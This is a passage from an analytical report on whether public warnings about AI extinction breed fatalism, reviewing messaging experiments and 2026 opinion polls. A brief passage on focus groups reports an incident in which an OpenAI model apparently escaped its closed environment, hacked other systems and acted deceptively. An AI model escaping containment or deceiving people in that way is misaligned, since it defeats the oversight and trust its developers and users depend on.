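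Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms (by 0.18 on the same scale). One result in the second experiment did point towards distraction, as the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a 10-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and the third and largest experiment found a change of +0.11, which could easily be chance. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if none were true.

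In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes describes the finding cautiously, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones. The caution is sensible, because an experiment on readers, who can rate both dangers highly, can't show which one a parliament would address if it had time for only one AI bill.

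People in every group thought existential harms were less likely than immediate ones. They rated the two about equal in impact, though one would expect extinction to score far higher than biased software. Perhaps people found it hard to rate the impact of something they did not expect to happen. If so, they mainly responded to extinction warnings with doubt, and making the consequences sound worse would not have changed that.

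Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their main article reports results only for beliefs about risk.

### One victim or many

Tabi Ward led an experiment on a problem that is hard for extinction warnings to avoid. People often feel more for one person in need than for many, and a catastrophe that could kill billions has no victims yet.

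Ward and colleagues wrote short stories about several AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the problem's scale. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

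Every story increased concern, and the stories with a victim increased it more. Participants also rated those stories as more vivid, which statistically accounted for the larger increase in concern. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Unlike the others, which were based on real news reports, it described an imagined future event.

This result is encouraging for advocates because it suggests that a danger can move people before it happens. But a chemical weapon that kills one person is easy to picture and doesn't require the reader to believe that machines could take over. And Ward's stories increased concern about AI risks in general, which may not be the same as concern about extinction.

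Making a danger seem closer in time may have less effect. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Menon and Zhang told Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people who read that it was decades away. They may not have believed the dates. The survey took place in March 2024, and people might respond differently after two more years of progress in AI.

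### From an opinion to a signature

Only one of the large experiments recorded what people did. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read a fictional politician's statement about automation and AI, and others read none. The statement had three versions, none of which mentioned extinction. The optimistic version predicted new jobs and higher productivity, the pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and the balanced version combined the two.

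The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, and whether participants would sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

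The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want a policy response but no more willing to sign anything.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but not for the pessimistic one, which is the closest to a warning. All three statements ended with the politician promising to act, so some readers may have felt that the problem was being handled, which would be free-riding rather than despair.

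Overall, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, and about 3% of the sample did. That is roughly one signature for every 14 people who said they would sign, a far larger gap than the one in the health studies described earlier. The gap is partly because the survey company would not allow a link next to the question, so people had to reach the end of the survey and then go to another website.

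The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment shows how rarely people follow through, but not whether a pessimistic message changes that. Just over half of the signatures went to the balanced petition, 36% to the pessimistic one and 12% to the optimistic one.

When the researchers contacted 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on policy preferences. The effects of a single message about AI may fade as quickly as those of *The Day After* did.

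The pessimistic AI statement increased concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic, whereas the doom message in the 63-country climate test reduced support for climate policy among doubters. This fits the idea that people who have not yet taken sides on AI have less to defend, though a forecast of unemployment is also much easier to accept than a forecast of extinction.

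In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) studied voting intentions. They told voters a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI, both chosen at random, and asked whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for that person. Supporters of both Donald Trump and Kamala Harris favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harms to children. None of the candidates warned about extinction. Toscano and Stone also advise readers to treat what people say about switching votes cautiously.

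### Before-and-after studies

In several smaller studies, participants answered the same questions before and after a message, usually without a control group. These studies tend to report large changes, probably in part because participants can guess what the researcher hopes to find.

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* reports ten surveys of 50 people each, which Georgiadis (2023) ran for the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks. Participants read a news article or watched a video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 percentage points more than articles.

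Georgiadis also asked people to list the events most likely to cause human extinction. After reading the article or watching the video, an average of 40% moved AI up their list or added it for the first time. This may be the more useful result. In related research by the same organisation, more than 90% of people didn't mention AI when asked for three possible causes of extinction, so a first warning may simply introduce many people to the idea.

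One reader of the research objected that its success should not depend on how many people had "a new nightmare". A defender replied that people have a right to know, and reported hearing of no one who had become very stressed by the information. This was an impression rather than a measurement, and people who were distressed may not have told the researchers.

In a pilot study, Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four readings on catastrophic risk (about three minutes long on average) and then asked whether it had changed their minds. 79% said they were more concerned, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that public opinion on catastrophic risk is easy to influence, but these figures are weak evidence for that. Wilson did not record participants' views beforehand, 20 of the 100 were friends and family, and asking people whether a text has made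 them more concerned invites them to agree. A story about gradual loss of control scored highest, but the differences between the readings were not statistically significant.

The campaign site AIGSI × AISGF uses a similar question to evaluate a chatbot that argues AI might kill everyone. On average, users reported moving nearly halfway towards completely changing their minds. People who talk to such a chatbot long enough to rate it are probably more open to persuasion than most.

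#### Newcomers and experts

In the survey at Soares's Harvard talk, the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both times. But 54 of them didn't change their answer, and the rise came mainly from people who knew less about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
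| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row is based on two people who lowered their estimates, so it can't show that experts found the talk unconvincing. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have given more weight to the counterarguments Kestin raised on stage. The experts may also have heard most of the arguments before.

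People had to answer the survey question assuming that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Their answers therefore measured p, the chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes, but not q, the chance if people do what the advocates want. The survey would have recorded the same rise whether the talk left people more determined or more hopeless.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after a short, randomly assigned reading. Three of the four readings were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing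 malicious uses of AI, did not mention existential risk and served as a baseline.

Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was not significant, and Aschenbrenner's emotional scenario had about the same effect as the *WIRED* article. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Field thinks people may be defensive or find it hard to update their beliefs, but some of the respondents' comments sound more like ordinary disagreement. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to forecasts that simply extend a line on a graph.

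Before reading anything, 77% of these experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those who knew least about AI safety research tended to be the least worried, although this could be because worried people read more about it. Advocates who want to persuade this audience probably don't need a more frightening text.

### How a ranking of messages works

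*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the study that critics of extinction warnings can cite most directly. It used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) to rank messages about AI, in order to learn which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

People in a MaxDiff survey see a few messages at a time and choose the most and least compelling. This prevents them from giving high marks to everything, a common problem with ratings. A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they chose it as least compelling, and divide the result by the number of times they saw it.

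| Message about | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 4 | 1 | +0.3 |
| Bias | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 0 | 5 | −0.5 |

A real survey has too many messages to show at once, so each person sees a series of random subsets. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions with four messages in each, so each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey.

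Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

#### Why the ranking can't show fatalism

The scores in the example add up to zero, as they always do when everyone has to choose a best and a worst message, so some message has to come last even if all of them are good.

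Trippenbach and colleagues did not include a control group that saw no message, so their ranking of messages can't show whether the extinction message made people more or less willing to act. Suppose people who have seen no message score 5 on a 0 to 10 scale of willingness to act, and the messages about jobs, children and bias raise this to 9, 8 and 7. The extinction message would come last whether it raised the score to 6 or lowered it to 3.

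Even if the extinction messages did backfire, a ranking would not show whether the cause was fear, disbelief, boredom, fatalism or poor wording.

The wording of a single message can change a theme's score a lot. The mental health theme scored poorly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average was zero. There were only three messages about existential risk, so it is hard to know whether people disliked the subject or those particular messages.

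People who rank messages are also judging what would persuade them, and people predicted such effects poorly in the studies of health booklets and tree planting. Even the winning theme, jobs, may not lead to much political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

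Extinction ranks higher in other question formats. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that when Americans rated reasons not to develop advanced AI, "replacement" and "extinction" came top. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and extinction is a more natural answer to a question about superhuman AI than to one about AI in general. Toscano and Stone asked voters to judge separately whether each of several harms should bring AI companies major fines. About 70% supported them for a chatbot that persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% for a loss of control in which an AI system goes rogue and shuts down a power plant.

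### Three explanations for the low score

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why people respond badly to extinction messages, but acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for any of them in the case of AI.

They first appeal to mortality avoidance, an idea from terror management theory. On this view, a sentence like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" reminds people of their own death, and they defend themselves by dismissing the message. But the theory has replicated poorly, and the study's own results point the other way. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about mass death and count as catastrophic framings under the definition used here, yet they came third of the six themes. The children theme did better still, and in focus groups people repeatedly brought up the deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. If reminders of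 death made people turn away, both themes should have done badly.

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. If one grain is placed on the first square of a chessboard and the number doubles on each square, the last square alone needs about nine quintillion. Progress in AI could also compound if AI systems help to build better ones, and people who expect steady progress will think the danger is far off. The bias could plausibly lead people to misjudge when powerful AI will arrive. But it may not explain why jobs was the most successful theme, since large-scale job losses would also come sooner if AI progress accelerated. Menon and Zhang's experiment also suggests that telling people a date does not alarm them much.

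The third explanation is the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nobody has any experience to relate to an AI takeover. In 1983, by contrast, people could picture nuclear war because of Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War, and the researchers credit this for the success of *The Day After*. Surveys at the time, however, found that the film had little effect on what people wanted the government to do.

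This explanation has more support than the others. It fits Ward's results and the finding by Tannenbaum and colleagues that fear appeals work better when they stress personal risk. But "self" may be too narrow. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, and most of them presumably no longer worry about their own careers. They may have been thinking of their families, which would fit the small 1965 experiment where a threat to the listener's family persuaded people more than a threat to the listener.

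A simpler possibility is that many people don't think extinction is likely, so they have no need to defend themselves against it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls that found this, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated extinction lower than present harms.

### When a real incident replaced expert warnings

Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that plausibility is a large part of the problem. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it.

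The script began with current problems such as job losses and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with specific regulations. In the July round, it used warnings from the technology executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Before the August round, the full story of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, became public. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that people in July had dismissed as fearmongering now seemed realistic.

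There was no control group, and the script changed in other ways between the rounds. For example, it added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Small groups also can't give reliable estimates of an effect's size. Still, the result agrees with Ward's finding about vivid stories, and it gives advocates a real event that resembles the danger they describe, which they previously lacked. It also casts some doubt on warnings whose main argument is a list of famous signatories.

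In the July round, participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents and a switch to turn off AI in a crisis. Advocates may therefore not need a catastrophic framing to win support for modest regulations like these. Roniger's results suggest that fear matters more for a stronger measure such as a pause.

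Some participants still wanted something done but doubted that the remedies would work (low response efficacy). One liberal woman asked who would regulate the regulators, and others expected companies to ignore the rules. Some conservative men worried that China would carry on even if the United States restrained itself, although most of them supported a binding international agreement.

### What the studies measured

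The table shows which rungs of the ladder each study's main results concern, and whether the study had a comparison group that did not get the warning (or, for Menon and Zhang, the date).

| Study | Comparison group | Risk perception | Policy support | Stated intention | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roniger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
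| Ward | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Menon and Zhang (UC Merced) | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Battiston and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Total only |
| Toscano and Stone | – | – | – | Voting | – |
| Georgiadis | – | Yes | Partly | – | – |
| Wilson | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Kestin and Soares | – | Yes | Partly | – | – |
| Field | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | – | – | – | Ranking only | – |
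| Engagious | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |

None of these studies reports a direct measure of fatalism. Roniger came closest by asking how effective people thought regulation would be, a measure of response efficacy. But someone who doubts that a federal agency would work can still believe that an international treaty would.

A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an extinction warning, the same warning with a remedy, or nothing about AI. They could then ask everyone to estimate the chance of catastrophe if companies carry on without restrictions, and the chance if governments do what the advocates ask. Suppose the people who read nothing about AI answer 20% and 10% on average. If the people who read the warning answer 60% and 25%, they expect government action to reduce the risk by 35 points instead of 10, so they see more reason to act. If they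 answer 60% and 58%, they think action would barely help, and the warning has made them fatalistic.

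## What opinion polls show about people who fear AI catastrophe

Pollsters have asked thousands of people how worried they are about AI, what they want done about it and whether they expect governments to do it. The answers are enough to reject some versions of the claim that fear makes people give up, though pollsters have not run the direct test of fatalism described above either. Most of these polls are American, and the most useful date from September 2026, just after AI executives warned publicly about the technology and news broke of rogue AI agents.

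### How many people believe the warnings?

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 US adults that Public First ran on September 13–15. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, made up of 17% who thought it "almost certain", 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Later that month, 73% of respondents to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

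Far fewer people say that extinction is likely. Only 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in late May and early June said so, according to Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

Events that summer may explain part of the gap between 27% and 73%, but wording probably explains more. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can honestly say they are concerned about it, but not that it is likely. "How concerned are you?" is also ambiguous, because some people answer based on how likely the disaster seems and others based on how bad it would be. A fatalist might even say "not concerned", as Fiske's "altruistic fatalists" might have about nuclear war.

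Some people who fear for human survival worry more about human misuse of AI than about a machine takeover. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

The number also depends on what the question asks about. In one YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Since AI is a technology, at least as many people should worry about technology in general as about AI. Yet when YouGov asked 20,810 Americans about AI in 2023, 46% were concerned. The surveys took place at different times, but naming AI probably brings a more vivid danger to mind. In 2023, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did, so a poll that asks only about AI can make it look like a more distinctive fear than it is.

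In the Politico poll, about half of respondents believed that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity mean it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. The share who believed them is surprisingly high, given that 74% of respondents to the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in AI leaders.

### What changed, and when

A single poll can't show whether warnings changed anyone's mind, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare. Quinnipiac University has asked one question three times, including in the March 2026 edition of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

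| Effect of AI on day-to-day life | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |

Americans had turned against AI before the September warnings, and the warnings did not visibly increase their opposition. However, the poll question is about daily life, and people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse.

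YouGov's question about AI ending the human race is more relevant. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% are now, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov had already recorded a rise in concern after March 2025, so the increase among liberals may also have begun well before September.

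Worry about more immediate harms has grown too. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers fear technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that young adults' concern about AI has kept rising.

Opinion changed fastest on local data centres. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a panel survey that interviewed mostly the same people in February–March and again in June–July. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years fell from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition to a local data centre also rose, from 65% in March to 72% in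 September.

Opponents seem to be motivated by local problems rather than the risk of extinction. In March, Quinnipiac offered them three possible reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Residents can see what they would need to stop to prevent these problems.

### Liberals and conservatives move apart

Whether AI looks like a partisan issue depends on what the poll measures. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wide gap between the parties in the share who call AI's risks "very serious". Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no gap in the share who saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 separate worries and found no significant link between politics and overall concern.

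These results are compatible because nearly everyone in both parties sees some risk, but Democrats are more likely to see a grave one. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a similar divide over the speed of development in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) shows that the parties are much closer on regulation.

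| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | Ortutay and Sanders |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | The Express Tribune |
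| Development should pause | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | The Express Tribune |
| AI should be strictly regulated | 62% | 57% | Rutgers University |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | University of Wisconsin–Madison |

Terror management theory predicts that talk of extinction will push people towards their existing political views, and this divergence superficially fits. A simpler explanation is that people take cues from politicians. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down and played down the existential risk. The Rutgers survey also found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, this had changed to 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while overall confidence barely changed. The presidency changed hands in between, so some people may have been judging whoever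 was in charge of AI policy.

Conservatives have heard many of the same warnings as liberals without becoming more afraid, so their flat level of concern is not a sign of despair.

### Slow down, pause or stop

Large majorities want limits on AI. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development.

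Support for halting AI development depends on the options a poll offers. Politico asked people to choose between pausing, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing, because of the benefits. They preferred a pause by 48% to 31%. In the same month, Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose slowing down. Some of that 47% would presumably have chosen to stop if Quinnipiac had not offered the option to slow down. Advocates of a pause can therefore cite one poll to say that half of Americans want one, while opponents can cite the other to say that most Americans don't want to stop.

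Poll answers also depend on the reasons attached to each option, and few people will reject an option described as careful. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China.

A treaty has much less support than caution in general. Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries or act independently, and voters split 51% to 49%. About 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordination, while 6 in 10 Republicans favoured independence. The question was about coordination in general, not an agreement that would bind China. The conservative men in the Engagious focus groups were more favourable to a treaty, but they had first heard a long argument for taking the risks seriously.

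### Are frightened people giving up?

If fear of extinction makes people fatalistic, those who are most afraid should be less willing to support limits on AI. Pollsters usually break their results down by party, age and sex rather than by level of fear. But if large enough majorities in the same poll fear extinction and support limits, we can calculate at least how many people belong to both groups.

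In Quinnipiac's September poll, at least 68% of people who were concerned about human survival wanted companies to stop or slow down AI. The poll found that 73% of the sample were concerned and 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down. Even if the other 23%, who wanted neither or gave no answer, were all concerned, 50% of the sample would still be both concerned and in favour of stopping or slowing, which is 50 of every 73 concerned people. By the same calculation, at least 81% of concerned people supported independent safety standards, as did at least 63% of those who were *very* concerned. The true figures are probably higher than these minimums, which are also subject to sampling error.

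Most people who fear AI catastrophe therefore also support limits on AI. We can't tell from the calculation whether fear increases support, since people who aren't worried may be just as keen on standards. Some fearful people may also have given up. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of Americans saw the risk and did not choose a pause. Some of them may think a pause would be useless, while others may fear China more or think the benefits are worth a moderate risk.

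Comparisons between groups also show no sign that the more pessimistic ones have lost interest in policy. In the Annenberg survey, adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to expect AI to harm the country (47% versus 30%) and slightly more likely to say that government had done too little about it (74% versus 70%). People who never used AI were more pessimistic than heavy users and also wanted more regulation. These comparisons can mislead, however, because the pessimists in a group may not be the ones who want regulation.

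The Politico poll also gives a rough upper limit on the share of people who hold the most extreme kind of fatalism, the belief that AI will kill everyone whatever people do. Anyone who believes this should have said that destruction was "almost certain", and 17% did. The true share is probably lower, because the question did not separate what will happen if nobody acts from what will happen if governments do. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are not fatalists, might choose the same answer if they took the question to mean the default outcome.

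#### Low expectations of government

Many more people doubt that the federal government will act. A May 2026 CBS News poll asked whether it would pass policies to ensure appropriate use of AI (Elektrine, *CBS News poll finds most doubt government will ensure AI used appropriately*, 2026). Only 6% said it certainly would and 26% said it probably would, while 47% said it probably would not and 20% said it certainly would not (CBS News, 2026). Democrats and independents mostly doubted that it would, and Republicans were split.

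People who fear AI catastrophe are pessimistic about whether governments will act, not about whether action would work. In Marlon's climate surveys, people with that kind of pessimism tended to support policy more. Two-thirds of Americans could therefore express this pessimism in a poll without any of them being fatalists.

Lasting doubt about government could still discourage people from getting involved, especially if they see no one to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 respondents trusted neither party on AI. Only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

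#### Feeling powerless

Ordinary people also doubt their own influence. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and then told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main worry was self-driving trucks rather than extinction.

Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico, similarly said of AI that "once you get that ball rolling, it progresses fast on its own", but added that the speed was not a worry. This is close to fatalism without fear, and a pollster who looked for fatalists only among frightened people would miss it.

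In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that more than half of US adults thought they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and that more than half wanted more control. People who say they feel powerless have not necessarily accepted their situation.

People also report a wider range of emotions than the argument about despair suggests. When YouGov (2026) let people choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned", 23% "scared", 14% "overwhelmed" and 11% "indifferent". As many people were hopeful as scared. The list did not include "helpless" or "hopeless", but few people chose "overwhelmed", which is fairly close.

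### Why so few people rank AI first

AI can look trivial or fairly prominent in polls depending on how they measure salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems a person considers important. The strictest test is an open question, because people have to think of AI themselves. Every month Gallup (2026) asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, all answers about the advancement of computers and technology came to 1% or less between April and September 2026.

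Polls that name AI in their lists get higher figures. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports two such polls from October.

| What the pollster asked | Share who chose AI |
|---|---|
| Most important problem, in people's own words (Gallup) | 1% or less |
| Top two issues (Jain) | 6% |
| Is data-centre construction extremely important to your vote? (EconoTimes, citing Gallup) | 30% |
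| Most important issues for your vote, with several answers allowed (EconoTimes, citing AP-NORC) | 35% |

Even 35% is low next to the 85% who named the economy and the 64% who named the Iran war in the same AP-NORC poll. The economy, healthcare and Iran also rank highest in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). A list that omits AI can't show how salient it is, because nobody could have chosen it. Gallup's open question has a milder version of this problem, since Gallup could count an answer such as "AI taking our jobs" under unemployment.

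In Jain's survey, voters who thought AI extinction was likely were hardly more inclined than other voters to treat AI as a political priority. The survey found that 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, and that 25% thought so but did not put AI in their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and put AI in their top two. They make up about 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else who ranked AI that highly. Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anywhere from 4% to 11%, which is a small share in any case.

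The title of Jain's article says that these voters "don't care", which goes too far, because people can care about an issue they rank third. Still, it is very odd to think human extinction likely and rank it below two other problems. Some of these voters may be fatalists who see no point in asking politicians to stop the inevitable. Others may be avoiding the subject, may have agreed that extinction was likely without thinking much about it, or may expect it to happen long after the next election.

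Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their lives. Other polls support this. YouGov found in April that 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, while only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned about their own jobs. People seem to believe in the general danger but exempt themselves, as they did with radon. This may be part of the reason fear appeals that stressed personal risk did better in Tannenbaum and colleagues' synthesis.

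Public opinion on AI now looks much like American opinion on nuclear war in the early 1980s. AI is not a pressing issue for most people, but that is no better evidence of fatalism than Americans' inaction on nuclear war was.

### How firm are these opinions?

People who give a worried answer in a poll may not have had that worry before the interview. Some people tend to agree with any statement they hear, which pollsters call acquiescence. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) used agree-or-disagree statements, such as "I feel anxious about the rise of AI", and 72% agreed that AI threatens human connection. If the pollster had asked whether people agreed that AI strengthens human connection, the share who thought it a threat would probably have been lower.

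Questions that offer both a positive and a negative option often get less gloomy answers. When Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 Americans how they felt about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% were pessimistic. Yet 57% said it was moving too fast. Some of them may still look forward to what AI will do, so we can't assume they are all frightened.

Researchers can test how firm opinions are by asking the same people the same question twice and correlating the answers. In the Annenberg panel, the correlation over about four months was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for opinions on local data centres. Views on AI's effect were about as consistent as people's reports of how often they used AI, a question about their own behaviour, for which the correlation was 0.66. Many people changed their minds or had only a rough opinion to begin with, though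 they were not answering at random.

Annenberg did not ask about extinction. Opinions about extinction are probably less stable than opinions about jobs or electricity bills, because most people have thought about it less.

Worry also does little to keep people away from AI. Quinnipiac found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI. People can find AI useful and still want the government to control the companies that make it. But if worry doesn't change a habit people fully control, it may not get them to protest either.

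### Outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than most other people. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The question was not about catastrophe, so the answers don't measure how many people fear extinction, but the differences between countries are a good reason not to assume that American results apply elsewhere.

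Low salience does seem common. In a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, found that people worried about AI but ranked it below many other issues. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), adults in 107 countries most often named the economy, work, governance and safety as their country's biggest problems. The interviews took place from March to October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), well before the warnings of September 2026.

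The UK survey that Devlin cites showed that Americans are not alone in feeling that AI is unavoidable. But this belief is about individual choice, and people who feel they can't avoid AI on their own might still think a law could limit it.

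## What the public and institutions did after prominent warnings

Most people who tell pollsters they fear an AI catastrophe also support limits on AI, but few rank it among their top political concerns. To find out whether they act on the fear, we have to look at what they did after prominent warnings. The two obvious periods to examine are 2023, when experts' warnings of extinction first made front pages, and the last four months of 2026.

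### The 2023 statements and Bletchley

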